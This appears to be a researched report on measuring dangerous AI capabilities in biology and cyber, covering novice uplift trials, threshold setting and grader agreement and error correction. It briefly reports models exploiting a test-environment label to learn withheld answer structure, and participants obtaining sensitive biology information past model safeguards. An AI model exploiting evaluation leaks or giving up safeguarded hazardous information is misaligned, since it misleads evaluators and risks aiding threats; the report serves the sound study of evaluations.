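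Astra was far enough below most of these thresholds that a modest change wouldn't have mattered. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on the protein-function test, and at most 0.45 against 0.75 on a test about how viruses interact with their hosts. It came closer on a fourth test, about engineered protein shells, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Both Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. Either threshold is well above the 0.288 scored by a simple baseline model. The scores don't show which threshold corresponds to a model that could help design a new biological threat.

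OpenAI had surveyed a larger group of 20 experts to help set a 30% threshold for an earlier test of protein binding. It is now retiring that test, partly because some versions of the model inferred from a label in the test environment that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI had meant to withhold that information. Setting a threshold carefully does little good if the test has a flaw like this.

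### Novices in a laboratory

Even a sound test with a well-chosen threshold measures what a model knows, but OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra. Such studies measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

The largest public trial of this kind is Active Site's, whose results FRI had asked forecasters to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The tasks used harmless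 materials to imitate steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial, the researchers chose finishing all three core tasks as the primary endpoint, or main measure of success. They also recorded results for individual tasks and for milestones within them.

| Definition of success | AI and internet | Internet only |
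|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the cell-culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Finished the cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |
| Reached the milestone in virus production | 10 of 77 (13.0%) | 10 of 76 (13.2%) |

The top row supports the headline that AI didn't help novices. But only nine people finished, so the result is also compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or substantially helping them. The 95% interval ranges from the AI group being about a quarter as likely to finish to being 2.6 times as likely.

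The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, many more than did. At the completion rate they observed in the internet group, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The cell-culture results support a more worrying headline, but how strongly depends on which participants are included. Among all participants, if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur 5.9% of the time, just above the customary 5% threshold. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figure is 2.5%. Restricting the comparison to regular attenders shows how AI affects people who persist, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment, because AI may have influenced who stayed.

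Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the previous four, so an early lead tends to carry over into later steps. The count also replaces the virus-production milestone, which ten people in each group reached, with an easier standard.

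A statistical model of how far each person got handles this overlap better. It put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled the results of all five tasks, estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers conclude that AI gave a modest benefit without substantially raising completion rates, which seems about right. But their analyses of progress were exploratory, and the pooled estimate's interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

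The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and had participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process. The internet group's 6.6% therefore does not show that one novice in 15 could make a virus unaided.

The trial also shows that a model can pass OpenAI's virology threshold without producing an improvement that a trial of 153 novices could detect. Participants had access to o3, which scored well above the 31% threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test. One explanation is that novices don't know what to ask or can't recognise a bad answer. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

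### Ten people and three definitions of success

A smaller study shows how much the definition can matter when each group has only five people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. They had two attempts at a three-day procedure to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein.

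On the first attempt, three people in the AI group completed all three days, compared with one in the internet group. Within two attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had done so. Mass spectrometry, which identifies the molecules in a sample, then confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. Depending on which of these results counts as success, AI tripled the success rate, raised it by a third or raised it by half.

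The paper's methods section defines success as detecting the protein, which supports comparing three successes with two. The first-attempt figures, three against one, are arguably cleaner because an expert briefly guided people who got stuck before they tried again, but they are still weak evidence. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, there would be a 26% chance that at least three of those four were in the AI group.

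Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but do not claim statistical significance. They argue that studies of this kind should record where people go wrong and how they use the AI system, because uplift has no settled definition and depends on the attacker one has in mind. Someone trying to cause a public disturbance might need only to finish a procedure, while someone with a specific target might need a certain amount of a product. Such records are useful for finding out how uplift works, but they don't give a developer a way to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

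### Novices who beat experts

Studies of tasks done on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Ten participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks, generally one each, under one of the two conditions. Success meant a correct answer or, on the longer tasks, a high score.

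The researchers' main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it. This figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The researchers estimate that accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The two measures diverge further as the starting accuracy rises. From 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would give 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The improvement is large on either measure, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

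The paper also reports that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Some of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time, though it did little for the novices who had only the internet.

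"Experts" here also means the average expert. On its version of the same test, OpenAI sets the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score of 31%, which is higher than the novices' 27.7%. The same score can therefore support either the claim that AI makes novices better than experts or the claim that novices with AI remain below the danger threshold.

A third headline is that AI models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The researchers think participants often failed to get the best out of the models. For a developer, this gap could be the most important result in the study, because novices could close it just by learning to trust the model more.

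One of the eight test sets, a long virology task, showed no benefit from AI. Novices with AI averaged 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of what AI could have contributed. They also left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so they graded part of the task out of seven points instead of ten. When they tested AI models alone on this task, they scored refusals as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. Novices with AI beat the average model here, but the refusals had lowered that average, so the comparison is little evidence of the novices' skill.

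Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is the share of participants whose written comments gave no sign of such difficulty, so it would include anyone who struggled but didn't mention it.

### The argument over OpenAI's 2024 study

Researchers already disagreed about what counted as a result in January 2024, when OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to plan steps in creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with only the internet. Graders scored the answers out of ten. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

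The dispute was about a statistical correction. A researcher who makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, here to 0.5% for each. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without the correction.

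The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI shouldn't have used the correction. In his view, it suits a search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether access to the model made people more accurate. Combining the accuracy scores and running a single standard test would have given a significant result. He thought OpenAI's mistake was probably honest but that it understated the risk.

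Marcus has the better case on the overall question, though a correction still makes sense for claims about particular steps or groups. The correction makes a study more likely to miss a real effect, which in safety research can be worse than raising a false alarm. A LessWrong post had summarised the study in its title as *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, and its text was later updated with Marcus's objection. People had therefore described the same data as showing "no effect", "mild uplift" and "significant uplift".

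Two years later, Hong and colleagues made the opposite choice and didn't correct for their four secondary outcomes, because they considered each task a test of a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold for each outcome to 1.25%, and even the cell-culture result for regular attenders, with a p-value of 2.5%, would not have been significant.

### Does a primary endpoint settle the matter?

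A defender of the "no uplift" headline can reply that Hong and colleagues chose their primary endpoint in advance to prevent this kind of argument. With five tasks, 22 steps and two ways of deciding which participants to count, some comparison was likely to favour AI by chance. The primary endpoint showed no benefit, so on this view the other results only suggest what the next trial should test.

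This is right about which result is most likely to be a fair test. Registration also made later changes easier to judge. After the trial, the researchers lowered the yield required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure because they could give participants only small amounts of material. They made this change before they knew which participants had used AI, so it is less likely to have been an attempt to rescue a result.

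However, an endpoint chosen in advance can still be uninformative or irrelevant. Finishing all three tasks is close to what an attacker would need, but so few people managed it that the trial couldn't distinguish a useless assistant from a fairly dangerous one. Counting completed steps would give an earlier warning, but it would have the same drawback as partial credit in ExploitBench.

Choosing an endpoint also doesn't establish how much uplift is too much. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful" assistance to novices and gives no number. If a developer decided that doubling the completion rate was meaningful, a trial would have to distinguish 6.6% from 13.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the same one-sided 5% limit, the trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

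## How often do graders disagree, and how is it measured?

Two graders can apply the same definition of success differently to the same answer or transcript. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently graders give the same scores when they score the same items independently. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of items to which two graders give the same score. If a model rarely succeeds, raw agreement can be high even when the graders seldom agree on which attempts succeeded.

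### Two cases of 90% agreement

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 transcripts of a model attempting a difficult cyberattack as passes or fails. They then mark 100 transcripts from an easier test, which the model passes about half the time. On each test they disagree about ten transcripts, and each grader passes five that the other fails.

Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

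κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two graders would match if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

| | Hard test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 5 | 45 |
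| Both graders fail | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

On the hard test, each grader passes 10 transcripts out of 100. If they each picked those 10 at random, they would both pass 1% of the transcripts (0.1 × 0.1) and both fail 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. They actually agree 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. On the easier test, each grader passes half the transcripts, so chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

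When one grader records a pass on the hard test, the other agrees only half the time, compared with nine times in ten on the easier test. A third grader who failed every hard transcript without reading it would also agree with each of the other two 90% of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

As in the hard test, successes are often rare in dangerous capability evaluations. Only nine of the 153 novices in Active Site's trial finished all three core tasks, and GPT-5.5 reached the top tier of ExploitBench on two of 41 bugs.

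*BIABench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents analyze microscope images, contains a real example of the problem. A cell biologist regraded 20 runs without seeing a language model's grades. On the rubric's critical items, the two agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. The biologist failed 8 of the 221 critical items, and the model also failed four of those. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with the biologist 96% of the time.

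One objection to kappa is that it depends on how common successes are, which graders can't control. If two graders each misjudge 5% of transcripts independently, they agree on 90.5% of them whatever the test. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the attempts are real successes, but 0.45 if only one in 20 is. Some researchers therefore also calculate a prevalence-adjusted kappa, as in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). For a pass-or-fail mark, this is twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.80 for both tests in the table.

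The adjusted figure is fairer for comparing how careful two pairs of graders are, but the ordinary kappa is more useful to a safety team deciding whether to believe a recorded success. With one real success in 20 and a 5% error rate, half of the passes a grader records are mistakes.

### Other statistics and the usual cut-offs

Cohen's kappa works for two graders who both sort every item into categories. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes which statistics suit other arrangements.

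| Statistic | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more graders per item and unordered categories; the graders can change from item to item if their number doesn't |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, including when some grades are missing; works for categories, ordered scales and numerical scores |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, when the aim is to know how much of the variation comes from real differences between items |

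Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Its main advantage for rubrics is that, unlike an ordinary kappa, it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In the German clinical study, physicians rated questions as easy, medium or hard. The researchers coded these as 0, 1 and 2 and squared the differences, so a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium.

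The intraclass correlation has several versions, and some give higher values than others. If the figure for a single grader is *r*, the figure for the average of *k* graders is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is higher whenever *r* is between 0 and 1. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated 449 model-days of conversation. The correlation on the main scale was 0.82 for a single grader and 0.95 for the average of the four. A developer that uses one grader per transcript should report the single-grader figure.

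Some versions also ignore constant differences in strictness. If one grader always gives two points fewer than another, a version that measures only consistency will still equal 1, its maximum, even though the two graders could put the same model on opposite sides of an indicative threshold.

The usual cut-offs for these statistics come from outside AI. On the Landis–Koch scale, which was intended for human raters in behavioural science, a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban sees no reason to treat this scale as authoritative for AI evaluation. Krippendorff's guidance, from content analysis, requires an alpha of 0.800 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that determine whether a developer can release a model.

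Those proposals are reasonable conventions, but no fixed cut-off works well when successes are rare. The two graders with 5% error rates would meet the 0.80 standard on one test and miss even the 0.667 minimum on the other. The difference was more extreme in the delusions study, where alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings varied, and below zero for four models that almost never left the lowest stage of the scale. Yet the raters agreed most on those four models.

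### How often evaluators report agreement

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected statistic. The number may be 31, because Caban puts five papers that reported only raw agreement in a separate group. Eleven papers used a suitable statistic and explained why. Caban concludes that the other 80% left the statistic out, chose the wrong one or reported it incompletely.

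These percentages don't describe the field as a whole. Caban chose papers to fill nine categories, some of which were defined by how well or badly papers had handled agreement. Five of the papers did no grading of their own. Several others, including those on τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench, graded only with a program, so they had no second grader to compare it with. They could still have compared the program's grades with people's, as METR later did for SWE-bench Verified.

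Caban was also the only human who classified the papers. Three language models, from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba, then classified all 55 using the same instructions. The four coders reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper had used, but only 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the study's design. Their estimates of the share of papers at fault ranged from 61% to 84%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models supplied as evidence didn't appear in the papers.

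The count of papers without a statistic is therefore much more reliable than the 80%, which is why Caban gives it more weight. A second human coder would still have been a better check, since models can apply one person's instructions consistently even when the instructions are flawed. The lack of published figures is at least easy to fix, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for them.

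### RAND's automated grader

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a language-model grader for answers about laboratory techniques that could help someone make a stand-in for a biological threat. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, published by the American research organisation RAND, they reported that the grader matched human experts in preliminary tests, but said its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

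*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of automated grader on RAND's set of 48 biology answers, which a small language model had written. Three biologists with doctorates had scored each answer against a list of one to 22 points, and Dev and colleagues treated the average of the three scores as correct.

The best grader, GPT-4.1 with the biologists' rubric, missed the correct score by an average of 12% of the scale (95% interval 9% to 16%). Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology missed it by an average of 19%. When the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

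This supports the claim that the grader was about as good as three non-experts, and perhaps better, but not that it matched experts. Averaging the biologists' scores also hides their disagreements. An error of 12% would be impressive if a fourth biologist typically missed the average by 15%, but less so if they typically missed it by 3%.

The grader's accuracy depended heavily on the model. With the same rubric, Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores differed from the biologists' average by 26% of the scale. More detailed instructions could also increase the error. Dev and colleagues tested the graders on HarmBench, a set of 596 responses to harmful requests, and had a language model rewrite the rubric with more explicit rules and examples. GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% to 44%.

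A grader can keep its average error low by giving a typical score every time, a weakness similar to that of raw agreement. In another of RAND's tests, the graders scored logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from 0 to 6. After automatic tuning of the instructions, four models had exactly the same average error, 18.8% of the scale, probably because all four were giving every log the same score. Their error was still about as low as the research assistants' error on the biology answers.

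With the original instructions, GPT-4.1's error on the DNA logs was just 3.8%. But only one biologist had scored each log, so we can't tell from the data how often two biologists would have agreed.

### How closely experts and models agree elsewhere

Graders agree much more closely when answers leave little room for interpretation. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marked answers about Linux commands and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.949. Agreement was much lower in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), where two researchers used rubrics to grade models' answers about software security. Their kappa was 0.41 on 237 answers from one set of questions and 0.42 on 365 from another.

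The two statistics aren't interchangeable, but the Linux graders' weighted kappa was also about 0.95, so the gap is real. Both subjects involve computing, but an explanation of a security flaw can be partly right, while a command usually works or doesn't. A senior researcher settled the disagreements in the security study, which gave every answer a final grade but doesn't show that another team would have settled them the same way.

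Biologists can disagree just as much. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered set questions on research papers linking microbes to cancer. With three experts per question, alpha for the multiple-choice questions was 0.34, though the researchers cautioned that a single answer could change alpha a lot in such small groups. To test whether a language model performed at an expert's level, they added its answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement fell. This test reveals a model whose answers are unlike any of the experts', but the more the experts disagree, the harder it is to detect a poor model.

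Some of the lowest figures come from medicine. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot responses on several scales. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Alpha for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, one of the factors most relevant to safety, was −0.203. The psychiatrists disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, which suggests that an average over a whole test can overstate how well experts agree about the cases that matter most.

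Disagreement can also be larger than the effect being measured. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without extra written guidance. Two experts rated the quality of the guided analyses 0.39 points higher on average, but their scores for the same analysis differed by an average of 0.67 points, and their intraclass correlation was −0.15. The sample was small, and the researchers treated the result as exploratory.

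Language models often agree with people less than people agree with each other. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.835. The best automated grader, a single GPT-4o mini, reached 0.567 when compared with people. A panel of three language models reached only 0.432, so using more models doesn't guarantee better grades. A program that searched for expected text reached 0.049, barely above chance.

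Automated graders can look more accurate than they are when researchers compare only total scores. For *LabCompiler* (2026), a system for checking and repairing laboratory protocols, experts used the same rubrics to re-score a 30% sample of responses that language models had graded, and the totals differed by no more than 1.8 percentage points. That is good evidence about the average, but it can hide disagreement on individual answers because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model and an expert each pass 50 of 100 answers, their totals will match even if they disagree on every answer.

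*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, measures agreement on individual items instead. Graders choose between a model's work and a professional's, or declare a tie, and the researchers average how closely two grades match. They left out the usual statistics because their scores form an ordered scale. That is a good reason to avoid an ordinary kappa, but Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scales. The researchers' measure doesn't correct for chance, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement random grading would have produced.

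### When two grades are both reasonable

Two engineers grading the same transcript may disagree about whether restarting a server counts as fixing it. If the rubric supports both views, neither engineer is mistaken, and a second reading won't settle the disagreement as it could if one of them had missed a line. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise because the grader lacks context or because the rubric doesn't properly define the property graders must judge.

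Careless errors tend to be scattered, so a consistent pattern of disagreement suggests another cause. The psychiatrists disagreed systematically because they approached the responses with different clinical frameworks. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of graders scoring students' online research, one grader's marks differed from the others' on particular tasks. The study treated each grader's marks as an equally plausible reference instead of combining them into one correct answer.

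But a pattern in the disagreements doesn't prove that both readings are defensible. The same researchers thought the outlying grader might not have been properly trained to apply the rubric as the others did. The simplest way to find out is to ask graders whether they would also have accepted the other answer, but most grading forms don't let them say so.

Those forms don't record whether a grader considered both grades reasonable. Suppose that 20 of 100 transcripts are clear passes, 50 are clear fails, and in the other 30 the tested model restarts the server without finding the fault. A human grader and a language model grader both think that either grade would be reasonable for those 30. The form requires a single answer, so the human fails all 30 and the language model grader passes them. They agree on 70 transcripts, kappa is 0.40, and the score is 20% or 50%, depending on the grader.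 An evaluator would probably conclude that the language model was a poor grader, although both graders had understood every transcript in the same way.

If the human and the model had both graded the restarts as failures, kappa would have been a perfect 1. The published score would have been 20%, and readers could not have told from the agreement figures that another reasonable interpretation of the criteria gave 50%.

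Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting a response set, which is every grade that a grader considers reasonable for an item. They prove that single answers aren't enough to work out the response sets unless the instructions tell graders what to do when more than one grade fits. Suppose 60% of a large panel passes a transcript and 40% fails it. Perhaps 60% think only a pass is reasonable and 40% think only a fail is. Or perhaps 20% think only a pass is reasonable, while the other 80% would accept either and split evenly. The votes are the same in both cases, but in the second, everyone would accept a pass.

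Guerdan and colleagues leave the decision on doubtful cases to whoever uses the grades. A website moderator might remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading. A developer that wants early warning of a dangerous capability could count every transcript for which a pass is reasonable, and report 50% in the server example. A developer that wants to know what the model can do reliably might prefer to report 20%.

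To see how much this affects the choice of an automated grader, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic, fluent or factually consistent. They asked each model ten times per item, both for a single answer and for a response set (every answer it considered acceptable). The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. On one fluency task, a model that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

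These differences could reverse the rankings. On the toxicity task, when the researchers compared single answers, as is usual, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. When they compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions matched the human ones 30% less well. Researchers who choose a grader by the usual method could therefore end up with one of the worse ones.

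An important limitation of the experiment is that the researchers didn't collect response sets from the human raters. They inferred them from the raters' single answers, using a range of assumptions based on how the language models had behaved. The reversed ranking therefore shows what would happen if people resolved doubtful cases in a particular way, but doesn't establish that they do. Also, none of the 11 tasks tested a dangerous capability. Still, the proof doesn't depend on the assumptions about human raters, and it applies to any pass-or-fail rubric that leaves some cases open.

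Checking this might not take much data. In the same simulations, asking for both kinds of answer on only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. However, considering every acceptable answer takes graders more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales, such as a score from 1 to 100.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Graders can agree perfectly, on a rubric with no doubtful cases, and still measure the wrong thing. Caban gives the example of a program that checks an answer about the capital of France by searching for "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is", and a second copy of the program would always give the same result. Zhu and colleagues found a faulty log check in CVE-Bench that was just as consistent.

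Human experts can also all miss the same problem. Three biologists might all give full marks to a model's explanation of why an experiment failed because they would know how to use it. Their agreement would not show that a novice could use it, which is what matters for OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

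## How does grading error affect a decision about a threshold?

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 attempts to break into practice computer networks and copy out a marked file. The indicative threshold is a 15% success rate, and the model truly succeeds in 10% of attempts. The grader, another language model, is right nine times in ten, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. On average, it will report a success rate of 18%, which is over the threshold.

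### How 10% becomes 18%

A grader can fail an attempt that succeeded or pass one that failed. Its sensitivity is the share of true successes it passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures it fails. Kappa combines both kinds of mistake into one number, but a threshold decision depends on which kind is more common.

The recorded passes are the true successes that the grader recognises plus the failures that it wrongly lets through:

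observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the example, the reported pass rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%, so half the reported passes are grading errors. A model that never copied a file would still score 10%. If the true rate were 60%, the same grader would report 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%, slightly too low.

The mistakes cancel out at one true success rate, which is 50% for this grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of another grader, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, that overstates every true rate below 75%. When successes are rare, a grader sees many more failures than successes, so wrongly passing even a small share of the failures can outweigh the successes it misses.

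Running more tasks doesn't help, as the server example showed. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the 18% score is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or about 2.7 points, and the model reaches the threshold nearly nine times in ten. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the model reaches the threshold almost every time.

### Correcting the score

A developer that knows the grader's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

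true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language-model graders. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the threshold instead of the score. With this grader, a true rate at the 15% threshold would produce an observed rate of 22%, so the observed 18% should be compared with 22%.

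The developer has to estimate the error rates by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts. A small mistake in the specificity estimate can change the decision. If specificity is really 85%, an observed rate of 18% implies a true rate of 4%. If it is really 95%, the true rate is just over 15%, and the model has crossed the threshold. The same uncertainty about sensitivity only moves the true rate between 9.4% and 10.7%. When successes are rare, the developer should spend most of its expert time checking failures. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to work out how best to divide that time between successes and failures.

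Suppose experts label 50 true successes and 50 true failures, and the grader gets 45 of each right. The basic version of Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected rate a 95% interval from 0% to about 22%. Even with unlimited tasks, the interval would run from about 1% to 19%, because the 100 labelled transcripts would limit the precision. The uncorrected score had a much narrower interval, but it was centred on the wrong rate.

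*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into similar and not similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers resampled both error rates when they calculated their intervals. This was the right choice because the specificity estimate is based on only three mistakes and is therefore uncertain.

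The correction can also fail outright. Its denominator is sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested graders on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. For one grader, Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on answers by the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using error rates from one model to correct another's scores can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected result showed, with high confidence, the wrong model as better. A developer takes the same risk if it measures its grader's error rates on last year's model and reuses them for a new one.

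An observed rate of zero can be just as misleading. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A grader that never passes anything has a J of zero, so the correction divides by zero. A later set of 220 conversations showed the cause. The language model had noted suspected bugs in 125 of them, but its rubric had no category for most of these bugs, and the final check didn't use the rubric scores anyway.

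Other methods cope better with poor graders or scarce labels. Prediction-powered inference starts with an estimate from the human-labelled sample and uses the automatic grades only to adjust it. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method stayed reliable as the grader got worse, though it needs fresh human labels for each model. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) limit their estimates of the grader's error rates to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the grader's confidence.

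All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the definition of success is ambiguous, the corrected success rate depends on how the labellers interpreted it, and calibrating the same grader against another team of experts could produce a different rate.

### When extra graders help

If three graders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. This lowers the observed rate in the example from 18% to 12.2%, and five graders would lower it to 10.7%. The developer has to take the majority vote on each transcript, however. Averaging the graders' total scores would still give 18%, because each grader's total is too high by the same amount on average.

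Taking a majority vote doesn't help if the graders all make the same mistakes. If they all wrongly count stealing a password as copying the file, the majority will be wrong too. A common measure of how much independent information *k* graders provide is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the measure to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similar models would not raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. Independent graders with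 the same error rates should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

Some of those errors may have been defensible readings, since the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two responses.

Stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent graders with the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was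 right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single model.

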